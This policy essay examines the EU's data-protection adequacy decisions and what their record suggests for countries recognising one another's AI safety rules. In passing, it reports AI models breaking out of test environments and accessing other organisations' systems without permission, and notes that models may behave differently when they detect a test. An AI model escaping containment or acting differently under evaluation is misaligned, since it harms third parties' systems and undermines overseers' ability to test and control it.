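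Finally, governments may copy European law simply because it is available. McNicholas and Crum (2024), in *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, compared the texts of privacy laws and found them growing more similar, with more near-copies than ever before. They attribute many new laws to governments following other countries rather than learning from results. They also found that laws resemble others in the same region more than they resemble the EU's own texts. A government drafting mainly for the Commission would be more likely to copy the EU directly, so this is some evidence that hope of adequacy wasn't the main motive. The evidence isn't decisive, because a neighbour's law may itself be a simplified European one.

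*The European model*, by the French data protection regulator CNIL, notes that China's 2021 law restricts transfers of personal data to less protective countries much as the EU does. The Chinese state's access to data makes an EU adequacy decision very unlikely, so China's legislators must have had other reasons for adopting this rule.

Countries that want to join the EU have a reason besides adequacy to align their laws with the GDPR, because members must apply EU law. Albania's law of December 2024 contains a statement that it is aligned with the GDPR, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank that maps such laws. Any study of adequacy should therefore exclude candidate countries.

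Schwartz (2019) concluded from case studies of the EU's negotiations that the adequacy requirement gave the EU "significant leverage", which it used flexibly. He also attributed the spread of EU law partly to its content, which appeals even to governments that never expect an adequacy decision.

### What the trade studies measure

The best quantitative work on adequacy concerns trade. Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions*, an earlier paper than the one that estimated a gain of 7 to 9 per cent, analysed exports between pairs of countries from 1995 to 2018. In simplified form, their model is:

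exports = exp(β × adequacy + controls + exporter-year effect + importer-year effect + pair effect)

Adequacy is 1 for a pair of countries in the years when a decision is in force and 0 otherwise. The exporter-year and importer-year effects remove anything that changed a country's trade with everyone in that year, such as economic growth. The pair effect removes lasting features such as distance and a shared language. The model also includes a separate trend for each pair, in case the EU tends to recognise countries whose trade with it is already growing. The coefficient β measures the change that remains, so a β of 0.073 means exports were about 7.6 per cent higher.

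They tried four definitions of digital trade, from a narrow one covering electronics, telecoms, publishing and computer services to a broad one that includes finance, hotels and hospitals. The table gives the range of their coefficients across the four definitions, converted to percentages.

| Trade measured | Estimated change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| EU with all countries that had a decision | +5 to +8% | Yes |
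| EU with the United States | +7 to +9% | Yes |
| EU with the other countries | −4 to +2% | No |
| Among non-EU countries with decisions, including the United States | +11 to +16% | Mostly weakly |
| Among non-EU countries with decisions, excluding the United States | −9 to −3% | No |

The estimates for countries other than the United States rest on very little data. The trade database left out Uruguay, Andorra, the Faroe Islands, Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man, which left at most Switzerland, Canada, Argentina, Israel and New Zealand. For the narrow definition, the estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about 8 per cent to a rise of about 11 per cent. The study therefore didn't find that adequacy raised these countries' trade with the EU, but it can't rule out a useful gain.

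The American result is stronger but not entirely secure. It disappeared with a different trade database, then returned when the analysis allowed for effects a year early or late. In the original data, the extra trade among countries with decisions was not statistically significant under a stricter method of calculating uncertainty. Every definition also includes computers and other electronic goods, whose sales depend much less on personal data than a call centre's do.

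For Argentina and New Zealand, the team used synthetic controls. Argentina's was a weighted average of other Spanish-speaking Latin American countries, chosen to match Argentina before 2003. After that, Argentina's total digital trade did worse than its synthetic control's, but its trade with other countries that had adequacy decisions did better, mainly because of the United States. New Zealand's total digital trade did better than its synthetic control's, but only the gain in trade with other countries that had adequacy decisions was statistically significant, and that gain came from countries other than the United States.

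These studies measure how much trade countries gain from an adequacy decision, not how well they protect privacy. Because the studies include exporter-year and importer-year effects, they also can't show how a new privacy law affects a country's trade as a whole. The largest measured gain came from Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, so trade can evidently grow under an adequacy decision that does little for privacy.

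The results suggest that the incentive is weak for countries other than the United States. But governments act on the benefits they expect, and few will have consulted econometric research before deciding.

### Missing evidence on privacy itself

No published study appears to measure the strength of privacy laws, their enforcement or companies' behaviour before and after an adequacy decision and compare the results with those for countries without one. McNicholas and Crum measured how similar laws are, but not whether they changed around a decision. Lynskey and colleagues examined only countries with decisions. In *EU adequacy assessments*, Mc Cullagh assessed the process and its criteria rather than what happened to people's data.

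Counting laws can't fill this gap, because a simple count misses revisions of existing laws, which Greenleaf now considers more important than new ones. In *The global trajectory of 50 years of data privacy laws*, he writes that privacy laws have reached an impasse in their conflict with "surveillance capitalism", meaning business models built on collecting personal data. An increase in the number of laws therefore doesn't prove that companies collect less data.

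### Applicants without a decision

Countries that sought recognition and didn't get it are the most useful comparison, because they also wanted a decision. Australia and Quebec are the best-documented examples, and both later strengthened their laws mostly for domestic reasons. Four African countries also applied, and in 2010 the Commission asked a research centre at the University of Namur in Belgium to assess them. Makulilo, in *Data Protection Regimes in Africa*, describes the results:

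| Country | Date of law | Namur's finding | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | April 2004 | No conclusion | The government was rewriting the law, few people knew their rights, and there were no court cases |
| Mauritius | June 2004 | Far from adequate for public bodies, better for companies | Broad exemptions, contradictory drafting and no decided cases |
| Tunisia | July 2004 | Inadequate | Exemptions for public bodies, and a regulator tied to the justice ministry |
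| Morocco | February 2009 | Too early to judge | The regulator had not yet started work |

As of December 2026, none of the four countries has an adequacy decision. Only Tunisia received a clear negative finding. For Burkina Faso and Morocco, the researchers mainly wanted more time.

The laws themselves are mixed evidence that countries legislated in the hope of an adequacy decision. Morocco passed its law largely to support offshoring, or handling work for foreign companies, so the wish for European customers clearly mattered there. But Tunisia's law allowed only Tunisian nationals living in Tunisia to process personal data, which would have shut out the foreign companies that an adequacy decision was supposed to attract. Mauritius, Morocco and Tunisia also required their regulator's permission for every transfer of personal data abroad, even to the EU. These rules don't seem designed mainly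 to win EU approval. Makulilo warned African governments against copying European law without debate or expert drafting.

The Namur team's report on Mauritius also shows that the adequacy test focuses on Europeans' privacy. Mauritian law limited people's right to see their health and social work records. The team found that this fell short of the EU's checklist, but called it "mostly problematic at national level" and saw few concerns for European data. Mauritius could therefore have satisfied the Commission while still limiting its own patients' access to their records.

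Makulilo suspects economic considerations influenced the assessments, because the four countries were popular offshoring destinations and would have received a lot of European data. He has no direct evidence, and the bad drafting and untested regulators are enough to explain the results. His comparison with New Zealand is more convincing. European regulators accepted New Zealand despite several weaknesses, partly because it was far away and would receive little European data. A poorer country with the same gaps but more European customers could expect stricter treatment.

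When Makulilo asked for the reports, one of the Namur researchers and the Mauritian data protection commissioner told him they were confidential. The university's catalogue lists the reports on Tunisia by Robert, de Terwangne and Gayrel (2010) and on Burkina Faso by de Villenfagne, de Terwangne and colleagues (2010) as confidential, although the Tunisia report had appeared online. Makulilo thinks the real reason for the secrecy was to avoid diplomatic offence. Secrecy also weakens the incentive to reform, because neighbouring governments and local campaigners can't learn what a country would have to fix.

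Saluste counted fifteen countries that had held adequacy talks by January 2021, of which only two, Australia and Monaco, had not received a decision. Her list leaves out the four African applicants, so a study that relied on it would make the process look more successful than it was.

### A study that could settle the question

In *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) combined records of data-centre openings in 158 countries with a classification of each country's rules on sending data abroad, and examined openings around the time the rules changed. Most countries saw no effect. In a group they call "downstream economies", about a third more data centres opened after the rules were tightened to the GDPR's level. Two checks support this result. Openings had not already been rising faster in those countries, and cryptocurrency data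 centres, which personal data rules don't affect, showed no change.

A similar study of adequacy would need three measures of privacy for each country and year:

- **Law:** Lawyers would score each country's rules against a fixed list, with separate scores for residents' data and data from the EU. The tables of legal features that Greenleaf has published every two years since 2011 would be a start.
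- **Enforcement:** Researchers would record the regulator's budget, investigations, orders and fines.
- **Company behaviour:** Researchers would ask the same companies to show or delete a person's data, once for a local customer and once for a European whose data came from the EU.

The two sets of scores for law and company behaviour would show whether a reform reached everyone or only Europeans.

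The data-centre study measures effects from the date the rules change, but a study of adequacy would have to start from the first talks, because the prospect of a decision may itself prompt a country to reform its law. Researchers would need the date of each application and the start of each set of talks, including those that failed. The Commission holds this information but doesn't publish it systematically.

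The comparison group should include countries that applied but have no decision, and countries of similar wealth and legal tradition that never applied. For every country, researchers would also record exports to the EU, membership of Convention 108, privacy clauses in trade agreements and major data scandals, to separate their effects from that of adequacy.

The Court's 2015 judgment provides another way to test whether countries improve their privacy laws because they fear losing recognition. It raised the standard for every country that had an adequacy decision, while similar countries without one had no recognition to lose. If the countries with decisions then improved their laws faster, fear of losing recognition is a likely reason. The GDPR came at about the same time, but it is a less likely explanation for the difference because both groups could copy it.

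The EU has recognised so few countries that even a well-designed study could detect only large effects. Researchers also can't now test how Argentine companies treated their customers in 2003.

Researchers could start with Kenya, which is still waiting for its decision. They could send test requests now to companies there and in a country such as Ghana, which has had a privacy law since 2012 but no decision, then repeat them a few years after the EU recognises Kenya. This would miss whatever Kenya has already changed in the hope of a decision, but it would be the first direct measurement of whether companies treat people's data better after one.

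## What the record predicts for recognition between countries in AI safety

Several proposals for governing AI would have countries accept one another's safety rules or test results. A developer that satisfied South Korean regulators could then sell in France without repeating the process. Supporters expect this to raise standards, because a country would have to improve its rules before others accepted them. Adequacy decisions have offered much the same bargain for privacy since 2000, so their record is some guide to what would happen.

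Recognition can mean several things, and they ask very different amounts of the other country:

| What one country accepts | Example | What the other country has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from foreign laboratories that check products against the importing country's own rules | EU-US agreement on product testing, 1998 | At most, the competence of its laboratories |
| Findings that governments produce together | Joint tests of AI models by government institutes | Nothing |
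| Another country's law and its supervision of companies | EU adequacy decisions | Its law, and often its regulator |

Accepting another country's law puts the most pressure on that law, and no country has yet done it for AI safety.

### What exists in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires some high-risk products, such as certain biometric systems, to have a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has approved to check them. A foreign organisation can currently do this work only if the EU has concluded an agreement with its country and the organisation meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance (European Commission, *Article 39*). Recital 127 connects this rule to the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 39*). The EU's existing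 agreements of this type, with countries such as Japan and Canada, predate the AI Act.

Under an Article 39 agreement, a Korean laboratory would check products against European law, so Korea could sign one without changing its own AI law. The article doesn't apply to the most capable general-purpose models, which don't need a certificate. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks themselves, and the Commission can evaluate the models. Developers outside the EU have the same duties if they sell in the EU, and must generally appoint a representative there. The EU therefore supervises American developers directly instead of relying on American supervision.

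South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, similarly requires large foreign providers without a Korean office to name a local representative. It also requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify and reduce risks. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$20,000). The Korean privacy regulator's fine on Coupang was more than 20,000 times as large. Japan's AI law of May 2025 has no fines. The government can investigate and advise companies, which are expected to cooperate.

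In 2024 the British and American AI institutes agreed to run at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly available model and to explore exchanging staff, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). They jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release that December. A wider network of institutes first met in November 2024. Neither country required a test before release, so the joint results had no legal effect that another country could recognise.

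In the United States, the main federal commitment is a voluntary one. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and ensure that it does not hack into other systems.
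2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), although it says that turning the steps into law later may make sense. It originally had no deadlines. The companies have since promised to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

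The AI auditors report to the company's own board, so a foreign government would need the company's cooperation to learn what they found. That makes their audits a weaker basis for recognition than Safe Harbor, whose members made public promises that the FTC could enforce.

The closest thing to a recognition clause in AI law may be in California's frontier AI law, as passed in September 2025. It lets a state office designate federal rules on reporting serious incidents as equivalent to the state's own. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rules then counts as complying with California's. The clause covers only incident reports, and California and the federal government share a constitution and courts, which separate countries do not.

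### Certifying countries

The most detailed proposal for going further came from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They would create an International AI Organization that certifies countries rather than companies. It would work as follows:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards together with national regulators.
2. It assesses whether a country has put the standards into law and can reliably enforce them. The country's own regulator supervises the companies.
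3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified ones. They can also stop exporting specialised chips to them.
4. After some lead time, a country can keep its certificate only if its own law contains these bans.

The fourth step deals with a common weakness of international sanctions: each country would rather leave enforcement to the others. Once every member's law contained the bans, governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing them.

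Trager and colleagues based this on aviation, shipping and money laundering. The UN's aviation body audits how countries oversee their airlines, and the US aviation regulator can bar airlines from a country that does not meet international standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. They also report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold.

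The money-laundering figures are good evidence that countries will change their rules to protect their access to markets. They are much weaker evidence about how much money criminals launder, which Trager and colleagues acknowledge is hard to measure. The evidence on outcomes is better for aviation, but aircraft also improved enormously after 1944. For privacy too, it is far easier to show that recognition changed a statute than that it changed what companies do.

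Uncertified countries would lose more under this plan than unrecognised countries lose under the GDPR, because the plan has no fallback like standard contractual clauses. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary from GovAI, the research centre where some of the team worked, says that countries with lax or unenforced rules would be excluded from valuable trade relationships.

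Trager and colleagues also consider a "club" of aligned countries that set their own standards. A club could start sooner, and its members would share sensitive technical information more readily, but countries outside would have less reason to respect its rules.

Later proposals have mostly been looser. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) suggests that countries recognise each other's approvals of AI models, for example under the EU's AI Act, and pair this with mutual decisions on data protection. But the AI Act doesn't require general-purpose models to be approved before release, so there is no European approval of them to recognise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes starting from the institutes and predicts that AI companies will welcome some harmonisation of their tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional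 treaty. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) links to a report that Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety.

In November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) set out criteria for rating countries on recognition and cross-border enforcement. One is whether the national accreditation body, which vouches for laboratories and certifiers, has signed an international recognition arrangement. Most large economies meet this because of their work on ordinary products, so it is weak evidence about AI. Two better criteria are whether a country has taken part in joint investigations since 2024 and whether it has ruled against foreign AI providers.

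### Early reform and narrow rules

The privacy cases suggest that governments would make most of their AI reforms before they won recognition. New Zealand restricted the re-export of foreign data and South Korea created an independent regulator while they were waiting for a decision. Canada, which already had a decision, failed to pass either of two reform bills. Israel and New Zealand later made only limited changes to keep their status.

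Recognition in AI may well come before reform rather than after it, with friendly governments announcing that they accept each other's systems and promising to fill the gaps later. They would give up most of their leverage at the start. Japan's and Korea's AI laws would then be hard to strengthen, because neither government would have much to gain from a fight with its own industry.

Governments would also prefer rules that protect only the country granting recognition, like Japan's Supplementary Rules for European data. How far they could do this with AI depends on the safeguard. Suppose a Japanese developer must stop its chatbot from helping people make a pathogen. It can apply a strict filter to users in Europe and a weaker one to everyone else, much as a Tokyo travel company can tag its European records. This would satisfy a badly drafted agreement but leave Europeans in danger, because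 someone using the weaker version could release a pathogen that spreads to Europe.

Other safeguards apply to the model itself, so they protect people in every country. They include securing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and stopping a model from breaking out of a test environment. A country that wants recognition to raise standards generally should ask for these first, because a developer can't limit them to one country's users.

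### Security agencies and executive promises

Recognition between countries in AI safety would probably not bring security agencies under its standards. The annulment of two EU adequacy decisions for the United States did not lead Congress to limit Section 702 surveillance, and the British Parliament loosened its intelligence rules even though the UK's adequacy status was close to expiring.

AI laws already contain similar exceptions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exclusions for defence and national security recur across the countries it surveyed and also appear in the EU's AI Act. Governments often regulate these uses through unpublished documents, so outsiders can't tell whether any rules exist. Even a diligent assessor would have trouble judging that part of a country's system.

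Trager and colleagues deliberately exclude military AI. They expect arms control to take longer and hope that civilian rules can serve as a testing ground for it. Excluding it is probably the only way to get an agreement soon, but it could cause problems later. Safe Harbor's national security exception eventually led to its invalidation, and a civilian AI agreement could lose public support if a military model caused an accident abroad.

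The American record also suggests that promises by the executive are easily undone. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. That June, his administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which Congress had not established by statute, and focused it more on standards and innovation.

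But whether a commitment lasts may depend less on its legal form than on who wants to keep it. Executive Order 14086 has survived under Trump, probably because American companies need it, while the PCLOB and the FTC have lost their independence although both were created by statute. The 2026 accord might last if it helps the six companies avoid stricter laws. But the companies would then have little reason to want auditors who find serious problems.

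### Withdrawal and the courts

The Commission has never withdrawn an adequacy decision, and governments would probably be even more reluctant to withdraw recognition for AI, because their own businesses would depend on foreign models. If the EU withdrew recognition from the United States, a hospital in Lyon that had built its records system on an American model might have to rebuild it. Without a fallback like standard contractual clauses, which let companies transfer data without an adequacy decision, withdrawal would be so severe a penalty that governments might doubt anyone would impose it.

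Trager and colleagues propose automatic bans to solve this problem. The nearest equivalent in privacy is the expiry date on the EU's adequacy decisions for the UK, which the Commission postponed when it needed more time. An automatic penalty only works if the people responsible for it can't easily delay it.

Only the Court of Justice has ended adequacy decisions, and it could do so because Max Schrems had a right to complain about transfers of his own data. A person who fears that a foreign model could help someone attack a power grid would find it much harder to show that the model affects them individually, at least before an attack happens. Unless such people had a special right to complain, courts would probably play a much smaller part in AI recognition than they have in privacy.

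### The 1998 agreement on product testing

The agreement between the EU and the United States on product testing is a useful check on these predictions, because it resembles Article 39 more than adequacy decisions do. It was signed in May 1998 and took effect that December. Each side kept its own rules and agreed to accept tests or inspections by the other's approved bodies. An American laboratory could thus certify that a modem met European requirements. The results varied by sector:

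| Sector | What happened |
|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment and electromagnetic interference | Went into operation |
| Recreational boats | Went into operation |
| Electrical safety | Stalled, because the US workplace safety agency insisted on approving European laboratories itself |
| Medical devices | Never fully worked |
| Inspections of medicine factories | Worked only after a revision in 2017 |

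The two sides had planned a three-year transition for medicines. Congress passed a law in 2012 allowing the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to rely on foreign inspectors, but the FDA did not start accepting European inspections until November 2017. It assessed each member state's inspectorate separately and accepted the last one in July 2019, 21 years after the signing.

This supports the prediction that the useful work comes before recognition, since the FDA's assessments gave national inspectorates a reason to improve. But the American agencies that would have had to trust foreign work blocked an agreement their own government had signed. Data protection regulators couldn't block adequacy decisions in this way, because the Commission makes those decisions and isn't bound by the regulators' opinions. An AI institute or regulator that doubted a foreign test could probably run its own,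 as the American agencies did.

The agreement did little to raise product standards because neither side had to change its rules. Its main benefit was sparing companies duplicate tests and inspections. Agreements under Article 39 would probably have the same effect, which may be worth having, but supporters of recognition mostly hope for higher standards.

### Where the comparison with privacy fails

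Adequacy mostly involves a large market setting the standard for smaller countries that want access. The EU could ask Uruguay to meet its standard without offering much beyond recognition. In AI, the leading developers are in the United States and China, and most other countries are their customers. If the EU, Japan and South Korea recognised one another, the agreement would cover few of the most capable models. The EU could still use access to its market as leverage, but its companies want those models more than they wanted call centre services from Uruguay.

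Refusing recognition also protects a country much less in AI safety than in data protection. If a company misuses a German's data in Ohio, the harm falls on the German, and the EU can prevent it by stopping the transfer. But Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. These happened during testing, so a country that had banned the sale of the models could still have had its systems hacked.

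This makes recognition a weaker protection, but it gives the recognising country a stronger reason to care how a developer treats people elsewhere. A European government has a stake in how a developer tests its models in California, even if Europeans never use them, whereas the Commission had no stake in the privacy of people in Osaka. AI recognition could therefore lead to fewer rules like those Japan wrote for European data alone, provided negotiators understand what they need to ask for.

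A country that recognises another's AI safety rules can also check some things for itself. European regulators can't easily find out what a company in Tokyo does with a customer's file, so they have to rely on the Japanese regulator. But anyone with access to a model can rerun a dangerous-capability test, and a government institute can compare its result with the one the developer or foreign regulator reported. Such tests can't show how well a company guards the weights or what happened during training, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Recognition would matter most for what outsiders can't check by testing.

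AI safety also has no agreed standard that a recognised country must meet. The Commission could compare Korea's statute with the GDPR article by article, yet even in data protection the Court took fifteen years to define "adequate". Two countries could both require "testing" but define it quite differently.

### Thirteen doublings between reviews

The Commission reviews most adequacy decisions every four years, which is tolerable for privacy law because statutes change slowly. But METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds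 half the time. Most of the tasks involve software.

If that rate held, the number of doublings between two reviews would be the interval in months divided by 3.6:

| Time between reviews | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | 13.3 | About 10,000 times |
| One year | 3.3 | About 10 times |
| Six months | 1.7 | About 3 times |
| Three months | 0.8 | Just under 2 times |

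The four-year figure extrapolates the current trend and isn't a forecast. Models that now complete tasks of up to 27 hours would have to complete tasks of about 140 working years, and few trends continue that long. Task length also doesn't measure danger. But even if progress slowed to a quarter of this rate, task length would double more than three times before a four-year review, and the models the first assessors had in mind would be long obsolete.

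The procedure takes too long. Brazil's decision was quick by the Commission's standards, but it still took almost five months, or more than one doubling, from the request for the EDPB's opinion to adoption. South Korea waited almost five years after the Commission made it a priority, or about sixteen doublings. South Korea's first review then came out about a year and a half late, which adds another five doublings.

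Frequent reviews alone would not fix this, because no regulator could reassess a country's whole legal system every three months. It would make more sense to review the law every few years and to check models whenever a developer releases a much more capable one or reports a serious incident. Assessors would also have to judge whether the foreign regulator can keep up, which depends on its staff and its access to models before release.

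Trager and colleagues want a technical body, perhaps with private as well as public members, that can revise standards quickly. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sensibly proposes a mutual recognition mechanism with regular reviews of safety standards, but it offers the UN's climate panel as a model. The panel's main assessments have come out five or more years apart, so it is slower than the Commission.

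### What trade law allows

World Trade Organization (WTO) law also limits how countries can recognise each other's standards. The General Agreement on Trade in Services lets a member recognise another country's standards, by agreement or on its own initiative. A member that does so must give other members a chance to show that they deserve the same treatment, must not use recognition to discriminate, and must notify the WTO. Saluste (2025) argues in *Cross-Border ‘Data Adequacy’ Frameworks under GATS Article VII* that these rules cover adequacy decisions. The EU has not notified the WTO of any of its adequacy decisions.

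Commission officials told Saluste in interviews that they can combine several legal tools to reach an adequacy decision when a country's law isn't enough, as they did when they added company certification for the United States. Only governments that had held talks with the Commission would know about this option, so others could complain of unequal treatment. An AI club would face the same objection if it privately negotiated special terms with a favoured ally.

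An import ban on AI from uncertified countries would face a different test. Trager and colleagues say it might have to be "necessary", which depends on how important the goal is, how much the ban contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. They think a ban based on agreed international standards would probably pass if it reduced the risks. They may be too optimistic about the last factor, because a country that can test a foreign model itself has an obvious alternative to banning everything from the developer's country. The ban would be easier to defend for risks that testing the finished model can't find, such as poor security during training.

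Countries could also rely on trade law's exceptions for national security. Trade law has hardly restrained adequacy decisions, since no WTO member has brought a dispute over one in more than 25 years. Trade law is still a good reason to publish the criteria for recognition, which would also make reform easier for applicants.

### Conditions for recognition that raises standards

**A country should get recognition only after its regulator has powers and has used them.** This condition has the best support, because South Korea had to strengthen its regulator first, while under Safe Harbor recognition came first and enforcement lagged for years. Under this condition, Korea's AI law would need larger fines and a record of enforcement, Japan's would need binding duties, and the American accord would not qualify.

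**A recognition agreement should ask for safeguards that protect everyone.** If it has no reason to ask for more, the other country may limit new safeguards to the recognising country's data, as Japan did with its separate rules for European data. A government will sometimes accept a general duty when a review identifies a specific gap, as New Zealand did with its notice rule. Security of model weights and controls on testing are good places to start.

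**Each country should keep the right to run its own tests.** The FDA can still inspect European factories even though it normally relies on European inspectors. The Commission could not carry out random checks in Japan and Korea after recognition, so it had to ask those countries to do them. This condition is easier to meet for AI models than it was for privacy, as long as developers have to give foreign institutes access.

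**Recognition should expire unless the parties renew it, and there should be penalties short of ending it.** The evidence for expiry dates comes only from the United Kingdom, where they probably made ministers more cautious. There is no evidence on smaller penalties, because the Commission has never used the ones available to it. Still, a government would probably find it easier to suspend recognition for one developer, or for models above a certain capability, than for a whole country.

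**Technical regulators should give their opinion before politicians announce a deal.** Regulators had warned about the problems that led to both annulments. The 1998 agreement also suggests that agencies can fail to carry out a deal they don't trust.

**People outside government should be able to challenge recognition.** In privacy, only private litigation has ended recognition. For AI, a treaty or statute would have to say who may complain, such as researchers, companies that use the models, or organisations that represent the public. But litigation is too slow to be the main safeguard, and the evidence that it works comes entirely from disputes with the United States.
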